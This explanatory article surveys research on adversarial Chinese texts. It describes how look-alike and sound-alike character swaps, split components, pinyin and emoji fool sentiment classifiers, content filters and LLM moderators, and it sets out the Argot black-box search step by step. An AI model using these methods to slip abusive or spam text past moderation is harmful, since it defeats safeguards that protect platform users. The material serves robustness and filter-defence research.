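# Automatic generation of readable Chinese texts that evade content filters

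## Background: Chinese writing, text filters and adversarial texts

An adversarial text is one altered so that an automated classifier changes its label while human readers still understand its original meaning. In Chinese, changing one character can be enough. *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a product review: 很不错呀，已经用了半个月了, "Very good, I have been using it for half a month." A neural sentiment classifier labels this review positive, but labels it negative when the first character, 很 ("very"), is replaced with the similar-looking 狠 ("ruthless"). To a Chinese reader, the new character looks like a typo, and the review still makes sense.

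The program that found this replacement is called Argot. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, first described it in *Argot*. Online platforms use the same kind of classifier to decide which comments, messages and advertisements to let through, and people often alter their texts by hand to get past these content filters. *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) shows comments by ordinary users that passed the commercial filters of Baidu and NetEase, two Chinese internet companies, after the writers had swapped characters for others that look or sound alike. Argot automates the swapping, and its developers present it as a way to find weaknesses in language software so that they can be repaired.

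### Features of Chinese writing

The character is the smallest unit of meaning in a Chinese sentence. Most words consist of two to four characters. For example, 你 ("you") and 好 ("good") together make 你好 ("hello"). According to Li and colleagues, more than 50,000 characters exist, but only about 3,500 are in common use. Writers often coin new words by combining characters but almost never invent a new character.

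Most Chinese characters are made up of smaller parts, called components, many of which are characters themselves. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models cope with disguised Chinese, gives the example of 加 ("add"), which consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). In most characters, one component hints at the meaning and another at the sound. For example, 波 ("wave") has the water component 氵 on the left and 皮, a guide to an older pronunciation, on the right. Research papers often call any component a "radical", but dictionaries use that word only for the component under which they list a character.

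很 and 狠 differ only on the left. They share the component 艮, which indicates the sound, so both are pronounced hěn. Liu and colleagues record the swap as a change of glyph (visible form), but it is equally a change to a homophone. Characters that look alike often sound alike for this reason.

Pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters, writes the sound of each character as a syllable with a mark for its tone. Mandarin has four main tones, which distinguish words such as 妈 (mā, "mother") and 马 (mǎ, "horse"). Many characters share both syllable and tone, such as 是 ("to be"), 事 ("matter") and 市 ("city"), which are all shì. Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking a character from a list of candidates. They often pick the wrong one, or spell the pinyin to match their regional accent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that native readers are so used to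 these errors that a wrong character with the right sound hardly disturbs them.

Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. The word for "Chinese characters" is 汉字 in simplified form and 漢字 in traditional form, and someone who reads both forms recognizes the same word. Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, assigns 汉 and 漢 separate code numbers, which do not indicate that the characters have the same meaning and pronunciation. Similarly, the code numbers for 很 and 狠 do not indicate that these characters look and sound alike. A program that receives only the codes therefore has no direct access to similarities that a reader notices at once.

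Chinese also has no spaces between words, so software that works with words must first split sentences into them, a step called word segmentation. The correct split is not always obvious. 南京市长江大桥 normally reads as 南京市 / 长江大桥, "Nanjing City Yangtze River Bridge", but a program could also split it as 南京 / 市长 / 江大桥, "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao". An out-of-place character can shift these boundaries and produce fragments outside the program's vocabulary. Some classifiers avoid segmentation by processing one character at a time, so researchers distinguish character-based from word-based models.

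The clearest difference between English and Chinese is the effect of deleting a character. Readers still recognise "foolish" when it is written "folish" or "fo0lish", an example that Zhang and colleagues take from *TextBugger* (2018), an attack on English classifiers. Deleting a character from a Chinese word tends to destroy the word or change its meaning. For example, removing 不 ("not") from 不好 ("bad") leaves 好 ("good"). Removing a stroke or component from a Chinese character is also harder than removing a letter from an English word, because the result is either a different character or a shape that no keyboard can produce. However, Chinese has many characters that look or sound like one another, while English has only a handful of look-alike pairs, such as the letter O and the digit 0.

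### Content filters

The simplest content filter is a keyword list. The program checks a text for stored words or phrases and reports whether it found a match, sometimes with the matching term. An operator can read the list to see why the filter blocked a message. Because the comparison is literal, a list containing 很 would match the original review but miss the altered one unless it also contained 狠. A keyword list also ignores context, so it treats a quoted insult the same as a direct one.

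A trained classifier calculates a confidence for each possible label for a text and outputs the label with the highest confidence. It has no list of forbidden words. Developers train it by labelling example texts and adjusting the model until its outputs fit those labels. For the review classifiers in the Argot experiments, Zhang and colleagues gathered 16,188 positive and 15,471 negative reviews of hotels, books and electronic products, and used four-fifths of them for training. The resulting models labelled about nine in ten unaltered reviews correctly. Moderation systems can have more than two labels. Liu and colleagues describe a Baidu service with categories such as malicious promotion and pornography, which classified one spam message as malicious promotion with 100% confidence. In 2021, Li and colleagues called neural text classifiers the backbone of the systems that detect abusive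 posts online.

Such a classifier has learned statistical associations between characters or words and labels. In the product review, 很 and 不错 ("not bad", meaning "pretty good") are associated with a positive label, while 狠 is presumably associated with a negative one because it appears alongside harsher words. The model has no separate step that checks whether 狠 makes sense in the sentence.

Operators can also give the decision to a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that answers instructions in ordinary language. The model receives the text to be judged and a prompt that sets out the task and the categories, and it responds in text. Wang and colleagues tested twelve models this way, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their prompts ask for a structured answer with the visible text as the model reads it, the writer's inferred message, a short interpretation,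 and a label. The labels are hostile, for attacks on a social group; abusive, for other insults and threats; benign; and context-dependent, for texts too vague to settle. Some of the models can take the text as a picture instead of a string of codes, which lets them use the shapes of the characters.

This arrangement shows where a judgement went wrong. A model may misread the characters, read them correctly but miss the intended message, or recover the message but choose the wrong label. Unlike the older filters, a language model can also return an answer that the surrounding software cannot parse. Wang and colleagues count such answers as errors.

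Any filter can make two kinds of error. It can let a harmful text through (a false negative) or flag an acceptable one (a false positive). Making the filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

### What makes a text adversarial

The definition in the research literature is short. Let f be a classifier, a function that assigns one label from a fixed set Y to every text. Let x be the original text and y its correct label, with f(x) = y. An altered text x′ is adversarial if

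f(x′) ≠ y

while readers still recover the meaning of x from x′.

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan script, describes how the classifier f chooses a label. The classifier estimates a probability P(y | x) for every label and returns the most probable one, so f(x) = argmax P(y | x). An attack succeeds when another label overtakes the original one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifier gives the review a probability of 0.80 for positive and 0.20 for negative. A change that brings these to 0.55 and 0.45 fails because the label stays the same. If one more change brings them to 0.45 and 0.55, the text is adversarial. An attacker can still learn from the failed step which changes push the classifier in the desired direction.

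The condition about readers matters as much as the formula. If an attacker deletes 不 from 不好 in a negative review, the classifier may switch to positive, but it is then right about the text it received. The Tibetan study writes the altered text as x′ = x + δ and calls δ an imperceptible perturbation. This suits images better than writing, because characters cannot be added together and any attentive reader can see that 狠 is not 很. An attacker needs a visible change that the reader can undo. Zhang and colleagues accordingly ask that the altered text keep the original meaning for the reader.

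A program can check the label quickly, but checking whether people still understand the text requires human readers. As a quick substitute, researchers often report the perturbation rate, the share of characters that the attack altered. In the product review, it is one character in twelve, or about 8%, excluding punctuation. The rate is only a rough guide, since one badly chosen character can make a sentence harder to understand than three harmless ones.

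The definition also assumes that x has a correct label. Whether a hotel review is positive or negative is seldom in dispute, but labels for insults and threats are less certain. Two annotators independently labelled each of the 980 items in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and their agreement before they reconciled their differences was 0.333 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An attack on a text that the filter had already mislabelled would not show that the attack works, so Li and colleagues started their attack tests from texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

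### What the attacker knows and wants

The difficulty of an attack depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and internal values, and can compute the gradient, which shows how quickly the model's confidence in a label would change if each input value changed slightly. A single gradient calculation indicates which parts of the text most affect that confidence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that researchers assume this level of knowledge mainly to test how well a system withstands the worst possible adversary.

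In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the answers. NIST separates attacks that receive the model's confidence scores from the harder case in which they receive only the final label. An attacker who sees the confidence fall from 0.80 to 0.55 can build on the change that caused it, but if the model returns only labels, both answers are "positive". The original version of Argot is a black-box attack that relies on confidence scores, which Zhang and colleagues regard as normal for commercial services. The extended version adds a white-box attack. NIST uses the term "gray-box" for attacks between these two types, in which the attacker knows, for example, the model's structure but not its internal values.

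An attacker may not even need to query the filter, because texts made to fool one model often fool another, an effect known as transfer. The attacker can train a substitute model, find texts that fool it, and send them to the real target. The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. A service that limits queries or hides its confidence scores can therefore still be vulnerable to texts prepared using another model.

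Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so f(x′) may be anything except y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label s beforehand and needs f(x′) = s. When there are only two labels, as with positive and negative reviews, the two kinds of attack are the same because only one label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks on news articles in five categories. Evading a moderation system with several forbidden categories is in practice a targeted attack, because the filter must label the message as acceptable. If it moves an advertiser's spam from malicious promotion to pornography, the message stays blocked.

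### Why text is harder to alter than an image

Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from work on images, and the methods do not carry over directly to text. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (2017), an early attempt to generate adversarial English text, explains that the image methods use gradients to make changes too small to see, whereas text consists of discrete symbols. Raising a pixel's brightness by one step out of 256 yields a valid image that looks the same, so an attacker can shift thousands of pixels slightly, each in the direction the gradient indicates.

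A Chinese character cannot be changed by a tiny amount, only replaced with another character. Classifiers convert characters or words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for these vectors. But shifting a vector slightly produces one that matches no character. The attacker then has to pick an existing character, and the one with the closest vector may mean something quite different to a reader.

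An attacker also cannot try every combination of substitutes. If each of the twelve characters in the product review had ten possible substitutes, there would be about three trillion versions (11 to the power of 12), including the original. A practical method must therefore include a way to choose which parts of the text are worth changing.

### From English to Chinese

Text filters were among the earliest targets of this research. NIST traces adversarial examples for spam filters back to 2004, before the wave of work on neural networks and images that began around 2013. Liu and colleagues credit Nicolas Papernot and co-authors with bringing the idea to neural text classifiers in 2016. That attack changed about nine words in reviews that averaged 71 and made the classifier err every time, but the altered reviews were very hard to understand. Researchers later took more care to keep attacks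 on English text readable. Zhang and colleagues list five common operations: inserting a space into a word, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike, and replacing the whole word with a related one. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (2020) reports that researchers had also begun to use pre-trained language models to propose the replacement words.

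Zhang and colleagues asked whether these English methods work in Chinese, and whether the Chinese script offers methods of its own. They describe their system, Argot, as the first of its kind, although they cite a 2015 paper by Chaya Hiruncharoenvate, Zhiyuan Lin and Eric Gilbert on getting past censorship on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, with automatically chosen homophones. Argot was broader because it combined several kinds of change and used the classifier's responses to choose among them. It adapted two of the five English operations and added three that use the sound, shape and components of Chinese characters.

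## Changing characters, and why the change misleads a classifier

Argot uses five kinds of change, but people who disguise their writing by hand use more. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted these changes into eight types in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. Three alter a character's visible form, three use its sound, one reorders characters, and one replaces them with emoji. They used these types to build CNTP, a dataset of 20,087 disguised abusive sentences, about 2,500 of each type.

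Four of Argot's five changes have counterparts in CNTP: similar glyphs, splitting, similar pronunciation and swapped order. The fifth, synonyms, does not. CNTP also includes traditional characters, full pinyin, pinyin initials and emoji, which Argot does not use. Neither includes look-alike symbols from other scripts, which Wang and colleagues study in *SinoGlyphBench*.

### Changes to the form

A program can replace a character with one that looks similar. Yang and colleagues start from 池塘里的水很清, "The water in the pond is clear", and remove the water component from 池, which leaves 也塘里的水很清. 也 means "also" and is pronounced differently, so the reader must rely on shape and context. The next character, 塘, rarely follows anything but 池 in a sentence about water, so most readers will supply the missing part. Some characters are too simple to lose a component but may still have a look-alike, such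 as 比 ("compare") and 此 ("this").

Splitting replaces a character with its components, written one after another. 精 ("refined") becomes 米青, which literally means "rice" and "green", and 树 ("tree") becomes 木又寸. This works because the components already stand side by side, so the split version looks like the original stretched sideways. Argot therefore splits only characters with a left and a right part and characters in which one part partly encloses the other, such as 起 ("rise"), made of 走 and 己. A character such as 花 ("flower"), with 艹 on top of 化, would no longer look like itself if its parts were written in a row.

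Too much splitting makes a text hard to read. Wang and colleagues consider the idiom 小肚鸡肠 ("narrow-minded") still readable with two of its characters split, as 小月土又鸟肠. When they also split the last character, readers had difficulty identifying the phrase. They therefore checked each substitution by eye and kept only those from which a reader could recover the original character.

The same benchmark replaces components with symbols from other scripts. 加 ("add") can be split into 力口, but it can also become カロ, the Japanese letters *ka* and *ro*. The two versions look almost identical on a screen, but a computer treats them as unrelated characters because Unicode gives the Japanese letters their own code numbers.

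Replacing a simplified character with its traditional form is the mildest of these changes. 乐 ("happy") becomes 樂, which has the same meaning, pronunciation and grammar. Yang and colleagues note that writers rarely mix the two systems, but one traditional character in a simplified sentence rarely keeps a reader from understanding it. The method works only on characters that have two forms, so it can't change 好 ("good"), which is the same in both systems.

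### Changes to the sound

Homophones supply the most substitutes, since so many Chinese characters share a syllable. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Argot replaced one 年 (nián, "year") with 碾 (niǎn, "roller") in a notice about examination results from January 2010, which changed a news classifier's label for the notice from education to current affairs. The two characters differ in tone, so Argot evidently treats characters as homophones when their pinyin matches without the tone marks.

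Argot also uses near-homophones, which it finds with two rules. The first swaps the endings *an* and *ang*, *en* and *eng*, or *in* and *ing*, which links 身份 (shēnfèn, "identity") with 省份 (shěngfèn, "province"). The second swaps the opening consonants *z* and *zh*, *c* and *ch*, or *s* and *sh*, which links 阻力 (zǔlì, "resistance") with 主力 (zhǔlì, "main force"). Regional accents often blur these pairs of sounds.

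CNTP groups homophones and near-homophones into one type and adds two types that use Latin letters. In the first, full pinyin replaces the characters. Writers usually leave out the tone marks, which can make the pinyin ambiguous. For example, *da ren* could be 大人 ("grown-up") or 打人 ("to hit someone"). In the second, only the first letter of each syllable remains, as in *sr* for 生日 (shēngrì, "birthday"). Yang and colleagues point out that a word for killing has the same initials, so a filter that treated *sr* as a threat would also flag birthday wishes.

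### Changes to order, wording and symbols

Swapping characters within a word often produces another real word. 计算 ("calculate") becomes 算计 ("scheme against"), and 海上 ("at sea") becomes 上海 ("Shanghai"). This makes swapping riskier than substituting a homophone, because a reader may accept a plausible word instead of looking for the intended one, as they would if the word made no sense.

Argot takes its synonyms from a fixed vocabulary, replacing 漂亮 ("pretty") with 美丽 ("beautiful"), for example. English attacks often choose the words with the closest vectors instead, which can replace a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad", because opposites tend to occur in the same contexts. When a synonym works, the altered sentence is ordinary Chinese, and a reader who has not seen the original has nothing to correct.

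Emoji can stand for the meaning of a character or for its sound. A sun emoji can replace 太阳 ("sun"), and a cow emoji can replace 牛, which means "cow" but is also slang for "great". This is common in everyday chat, so an emoji alone does not suggest that the writer is hiding something.

### Finding a similar-looking character

Homophones are easy to look up in a pronunciation dictionary, but standard dictionaries don't list similar-looking characters, so Argot builds its own candidates in three steps. The report's first example, 很 ("very"), can illustrate them.

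First, Argot looks up the components of the character in an open-source table. 很 consists of 彳 and 艮.

Next, it replaces each component in this set in turn with every other component on its list. It also removes each component in turn, and adds each component on the list to the set. Most of the resulting combinations do not exist as characters, and a checking function called Val() discards them. For 很, replacing the left side gives 狠 ("ruthless"), 恨 ("hate"), 根 ("root") and 跟 ("follow"), among others, and removing it gives 艮.

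Finally, Argot ranks the candidates by appearance. All the characters above contain 艮, but 狠 looks more like 很 than 跟 does, since 犭 and 彳 are both narrow and slanting. Argot measures this similarity with a Siamese network, which passes pictures of the two characters through identical copies of a three-layer image-recognition network. Each copy reduces its picture to a list of numbers that describe its visual features, and the program converts the distance between the two lists into a similarity score. Liu and colleagues trained the network on 16,008 pairs of similar characters from an open collection, after which it could score any pair. Argot keeps the candidate with the highest score.

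This procedure uses neither the meaning of the substitute nor the surrounding sentence, so it produces the same substitute for 很 in every text. The classifier's response determines whether the substitute helps the attack.

### One code for sound and shape

Argot searches for similar sounds and similar shapes separately, so a substitute that matches in one respect may be far off in the other. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an alternative, ISSC, which searches for both together. For 骛 (wù, "gallop"), according to the paper, Argot would offer either 凳 (dèng, "stool"), which looks somewhat similar, or 物 (wù, "object"), which only sounds the same. ISSC offers 鹜 (wù, "duck"), which has the same pronunciation and differs from 骛 only at the bottom.

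ISSC represents each character by an 11-place code that earlier researchers used to correct Chinese spelling. The codes for the two characters are:

- 骛: 5J04218127C
- 鹜: 5J04218127E

The first four places, 5J04, record the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. The 2 in fifth place means that the character's parts are arranged one above the other. The next five digits, 18127, are the character's four-corner code. This old dictionary system assigns a digit to the type of stroke in each corner and adds a fifth digit to separate characters that would otherwise have the same code. The last place gives the number of strokes, with letters for numbers above nine, so C stands for 12 and E for 14.

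ISSC compares two characters by finding the longest unbroken run of places where their codes match, separately for sound and shape. For example, 骛 and 鹜 match in all four places of the sound code and the first six of the seven places of the shape code. Because only unbroken runs count, a mismatch in the middle of a code lowers the score more than one at the end. ISSC applies the code to whole words and keeps the most similar ones as possible substitutes. It then uses an evolutionary search to decide which words to replace.

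The code takes little computation and needs no training, but it describes shape more crudely than a picture does. Two characters can have the same arrangement, similar corners and the same number of strokes and still look different in the middle.

### Characters as numbers

These changes mislead a classifier because of how it receives text. Software first divides the text into tokens, the units the model processes, and looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a character or a word, and in many large language models it may also be part of a character or a longer run of text. The vocabulary assigns each token an arbitrary number, which carries no more information about shape or sound than a Unicode code does.

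The model uses the number only to find the token's vector. Liu and colleagues trained the vectors for their classifiers on Chinese Wikipedia using word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words that appear near similar words. 很 appears before all kinds of adjectives, while 狠 appears mostly in expressions of cruelty or severity, so their vectors probably differ considerably even though the characters look and sound alike.

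Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect on a whole sentence with BGE-M3, a model that turns sentences into vectors. A sentence containing 小肚鸡肠 had a similarity of 0.67 to its split version and 0.58 to a version with foreign symbols, where 1 would mean identical. This is a single example, with no score for an unrelated sentence for comparison. Their main experiment is a better test. The models had particular difficulty with symbols from other scripts when they received the text as codes, which fits the explanation, since カロ and 力口 look alike in a picture but have different codes.

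However, training can put some information about a character's shape into its vector. In *CNM-BERT*, Wu and Yan (2026) tested models of the BERT family, which learn by filling in missing words and process Chinese one character at a time. They trained the models to identify the layout and components of a character, then tested them on other characters. On ordinary characters, BERT-wwm-ext scored 88.6 out of 100 for layout and 80.5 for components. Its scores fell to 71.4 and 47.8 on rare characters, and to 12.4 and 6.1 on characters missing from its vocabulary.

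The scores are probably high because components often hint at meaning. Characters with the water component 氵 tend to appear in texts about rivers, rain and washing, so their vectors become similar even though the model never receives their shapes. The model gets little of this information about rare characters and none about characters outside its vocabulary, because those all receive the same placeholder.

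Wu and Yan conclude that a larger model cannot recover information missing from its input. Their results support this for unknown characters, but much less for common ones. Since 很 and 狠 are both common, a model of this kind may well have some information about their shared component. But if a classifier is trained only to separate good reviews from bad ones, using that information to treat 狠 as a typing error for 很 does not improve its performance during training, unless the training reviews contain such errors.

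### When words fall apart

Models that process whole words face a further problem. Take the review 包装很精美, "The packaging is exquisite". A segmentation program should divide it like this:

包装 / 很 / 精美 ("packaging / very / exquisite")

If an attacker splits 精 into its components, the text becomes 包装很米青美. A reader can still see the original word, but the segmentation program finds no 精美 and will probably return:

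包装 / 很 / 米 / 青 / 美 ("packaging / very / rice / green / beautiful")

Three unrelated words have replaced the word that expressed most of the praise. A homophone has much the same effect. Replacing 精 (jīng) with 经 (jīng, "pass through") leaves the program with 经 and 美.

The program might also join leftover characters into a word that does not exist, such as 青美, which it could take for a person's name. A word-based model has vectors only for the words in its vocabulary, so it typically replaces every other word with the same placeholder or skips it. Either way, the model loses any information the individual characters could have provided.

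A character-based model loses less information. In the split version it receives 米 and 青 instead of 精, but 包, 装, 很 and 美 are unchanged, and 美 ("beautiful") is itself a sign of a positive review. The two kinds of model differ in a similar way when an attacker swaps characters. A word-based model treats 计算 and 算计 as separate vocabulary entries, while a character-based model receives the same two characters in a different order.

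### Character-based and word-based models compared

If broken words are an important cause of failure, word-based models should be easier to fool than character-based ones. Liu and colleagues attacked both kinds, and their results only partly support this prediction.

The clearest support comes from the targeted attacks on news articles, whose five categories allow 20 combinations of correct label and chosen wrong label. The target was a convolutional network (CNN), a classifier that looks for revealing groups of neighbouring characters or words. Argot nearly always succeeded against both the character-based and the word-based versions, but it changed less text to fool the word-based one. In the black-box attacks, it altered an average of about 20% of the characters to fool the character-based version and 5% to fool the word-based one. The word-based version needed fewer changes in every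 combination. Success rates differed most for education articles disguised as sports. Argot succeeded with 84% of them against the character-based version, changing 37% of the characters, and with 96.6% against the word-based version, changing 10%. With white-box access, it changed an average of 11% of the characters for the character-based version and 4% for the word-based one.

The results of the untargeted attacks on product and hotel reviews are less consistent. These attacks also targeted a second type of classifier, the LSTM, which processes a text in order and carries information forward from earlier parts. In the following table, the success rate is the share of test reviews that Argot turned into adversarial texts.

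| Classifier | White-box success | White-box perturbation rate | Black-box success | Black-box perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based CNN | 99.73% | 10% | 93.73% | 14% |
| Word-based CNN | 97.88% | 13% | 98.31% | 9% |
| Character-based LSTM | 99.93% | 10% | 99.73% | 13% |
| Word-based LSTM | 98.99% | 12% | 99.05% | 9% |

The black-box attacks again needed fewer changes to fool the word-based models, although they failed slightly more often against the word-based LSTM than against the character-based one. Contrary to the prediction, the white-box attacks failed more often against the word-based models and needed more changes to fool them.

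One possible reason is that white-box access lets Argot target a character-based model more precisely. It can calculate the influence of each character separately, whereas against a word-based model it can only identify influential words. But Argot had the same advantage in the white-box attacks on news articles, where fooling the word-based model still took fewer changes. The news articles were also longer, averaging about 1,000 characters compared with about 80 for the reviews, and were sorted into five categories rather than two. Each experiment used only one dataset, so the results cannot show which of these differences matters.

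Liu and colleagues conclude from the targeted attacks that character-based models are generally more robust, and they suspect this is because these models encounter fewer unknown words. Their untargeted results do not support such a general conclusion. Broken segmentation makes word-based models more fragile in some settings, but it cannot be the main cause of the failures, because Argot also made the character-based models misclassify more than nine out of ten reviews.

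When Argot could use only one kind of change at a time, pinyin and glyph substitutions had the highest success rates against every model. When it could combine all five kinds, it used pinyin substitutions most often overall. Glyph substitutions contributed more against character-based models, and swapped characters contributed more against word-based ones. This difference would be expected if swapping characters mainly damages words, while substituting a character also replaces its vector. But part of the difference comes from the attack's design, because Argot handled each character separately in white-box attacks on character-based models and so could not swap characters.

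### What language models can do with components and pronunciation

Argot's original targets were small classifiers trained for one task. Large language models learn from far more text, including dictionaries and lessons about the writing system, so they might connect a substitute with the original character. Researchers have tested this separately for components and for pronunciation.

In *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024) asked models to list the components of characters in order. Claude 3 named the first component correctly for 70% of the characters but the second for only 6%. GPT-4 reached 58% and 6%. The researchers think the models learned this from texts that discuss components. Such texts would favour the first component, because dictionaries often list a character under it. But 很 and 狠 share only their second component, 艮.

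Newer models did better but still scored lower than people. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on ten tasks in Chinese, English and Korean. The tasks included counting or reordering words and characters, taking characters apart, putting them together, solving riddles about their shape, and restoring characters replaced with look-alikes. Native speakers averaged 89.2% over all tasks and languages, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%. On the Chinese tasks, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 27.9%.

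Zhao and colleagues regard the low scores on the shape tasks as strong support for "tokenizer blindness", the idea that models fail because tokens hide the inside of a character, but some of the low scores may have another cause. In one of the hardest tasks, the model has to recognise a character drawn as a grid of binary digits. The character does not appear there as a token, so a failure may instead reflect difficulty with spatial patterns. The researchers also improved a smaller model on several tasks by training it on similar exercises, so although tokens make the structure of characters harder to learn, they do not make it impossible.

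Models do considerably better with pronunciation. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, asked models which of two characters sounds exactly like a third. For example, 包 (bāo) sounds exactly like 胞 (bāo) but not like 抱 (bào). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model in the test, was right more than 90% of the time when the wrong answer differed in its consonant or vowel, but only 72.7% when it differed in tone alone. The text-only Qwen2.5 models scored between 51% and 56% on tone alone, where guessing would give 50%.

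The models nevertheless contained this information. Ji and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict pronunciation from the internal vectors of a Qwen2.5 model. These classifiers predicted the consonant, vowel and tone of characters they had not seen in training far better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels did. Tone was easy to predict even from the vector that the model looks up for a character before any further processing. The model thus stores tone but does not use it reliably when comparing two characters. This weakness may not matter much for a content filter, because readers accept substitutes with the wrong tone, such as 碾 for 年. A filter that ignored tone could still match the two.

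It matters more whether a model can recover the intended word from a substitute. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) replaced the characters in common four-character idioms with homophones. For example, 人杰地灵 ("a fine place that produces outstanding people") became 仁截帝聆, which is meaningless but is also pronounced rén jié dì líng. They then tested three abilities: spelling the altered idiom in pinyin, finding the original idiom from the pinyin, and finding it directly from the altered characters.

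| Model | Altered idiom to pinyin | Pinyin to original idiom | Altered idiom directly to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.6% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |

If DeepSeek-V3 combined the two steps, it should recover the idiom about 99.6% of the time (1.000 × 0.996), but when asked directly it recovered only 66.4%. Yue and colleagues conclude that models have no strong direct link between words that sound alike and do better when they go through the pinyin. DeepSeek-R1 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the steps the researchers examined often go through the pinyin. Writing out its steps also raised the small Qwen3-8B's score from 15.2% to 56.3%. The three human participants, all students, each answered a small sample and were almost always right.

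In a second task, the models received sentences with a pun and had to identify the odd word and the word it stood for. GPT-4o found the odd word in 97.6% of the sentences but recovered the intended one in only 71.2%. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 98% and 78.2%. The instructions included the fact that each sentence contained a pun, which a filter processing ordinary comments usually doesn't have.

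## Choosing which words to change: the Argot search

A program that can produce substitutes must also choose which words to replace. Changing every word would fool most classifiers, but few readers would follow the result, and testing every combination of changes would take too long. Argot therefore first estimates how much each word contributes to the classifier's decision, then tries changes only on the words that contribute most. It uses the classifier's confidence to choose among those changes.

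### The search step by step

Zhang and colleagues describe the black-box search as follows:

1. Argot splits the text into words with Jieba, an open-source segmentation program.
2. It submits the text to the classifier and records the confidence for each label.
3. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and ranks the words by how far the confidence in the original label falls.
4. It keeps the highest-ranked words as the "important" ones and leaves the rest of the text alone.
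5. It goes through the important words in order. For each word it makes five versions of the text, one for each kind of change (homophone, similar glyph, split character, swapped characters and synonym), and submits all five.
6. If one of these versions receives a label that the attacker wants, Argot stops and returns it.
7. If no version does, Argot takes the one with the best score as its new starting text and goes back to step 5.

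In each round, Argot tests changes to every important word and keeps only the best altered text, so the changes build up over several rounds. It stops at the first word that gives the desired label, so the order of the important words matters only in the last round.

This is a greedy search, which takes the best single step each time and never goes back. It can miss a solution when two changes would fool the classifier together but neither lowers its confidence much alone, because Argot would probably discard both.

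The search does not measure whether people can still read the text. Argot protects readability indirectly, by using only its five kinds of change and leaving unimportant words alone. Some other attacks check the altered text directly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack on English classifiers that uses a separate language model to compare the original and altered sentences. When several substitutes would change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original meaning. *TextBugger* abandons the attack on a text if the similarity falls below a fixed threshold.

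A check of this kind can misfire on Chinese homophones, because the language model that compares the sentences may misinterpret them as badly as the classifier does. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) adapted English attacks to Chinese and tested them with and without a similarity check. The check lowered the success rate of homophone substitutions against a review classifier from 74% to 50% of the reviews that the classifier had originally labelled correctly.

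Liu and colleagues, who extended Argot, do not state how many words the program treats as important or how many rounds it may run. Both limits affect how many texts it can alter successfully and how many queries it needs.

### Ranking the words

In a black-box attack, the importance of a word is the fall in confidence after its deletion:

I(wᵢ) = f_y(x) − f_y(x without wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the word in position i, and f_y is the classifier's confidence in the original label y. The shortened text does not have to make sense or keep its meaning, because Argot uses it only to measure how deleting the word affects that confidence. For example, in a negative review containing 不好 ("bad"), deleting 不 ("not") should lower the confidence sharply, so 不 should rank high.

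Liu, Cai and Qi found that replacing 不 with a character that looked or sounded similar often changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. One of their reviews reads 不好，有味非常刺鼻，而且还慢, "Not good, it has a very pungent smell, and it's slow too." A BERT classifier labelled it negative with 99% confidence. After they replaced 不 (bù) with 部 (bù, "department") and 刺 (cì, "pierce") with 词 (cí, "word"), the same classifier labelled it positive with 89% confidence. To rank words, they replaced each word with a placeholder for an unknown word, whereas Argot deletes it. The placeholder keeps the other words in their positions.

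*TextBugger* had already used deletion to rank English words, and at least one Chinese attack with its own measure of importance appeared before Argot. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024) describes WordHanding, a black-box attack from 2019 that replaced important words with homophones. It also describes CWordAttacker, from 2020, which ranked words by deletion and replaced them with pinyin or traditional characters. Argot differed mainly in its wider range of changes.

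With white-box access, Argot ranks words by the size of the gradient instead. Each word's vector consists of 300 numbers in these experiments, so the gradient for a word also has 300 values, which Argot combines into one:

S(xᵢ) = √[(∂f_k/∂xᵢ,₁)² + (∂f_k/∂xᵢ,₂)² + … + (∂f_k/∂xᵢ,d)²]

In this formula, xᵢ,₁ is the first number in the vector of word i, d is the length of the vector, and f_k is the confidence in label k. Each fraction is a partial derivative, the rate at which the confidence changes as one number in the vector changes. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers. A word with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.4 would score √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and a word with derivatives of 0.1 and 0.1 would score about 0.14. Argot would try to change the higher-scoring word first.

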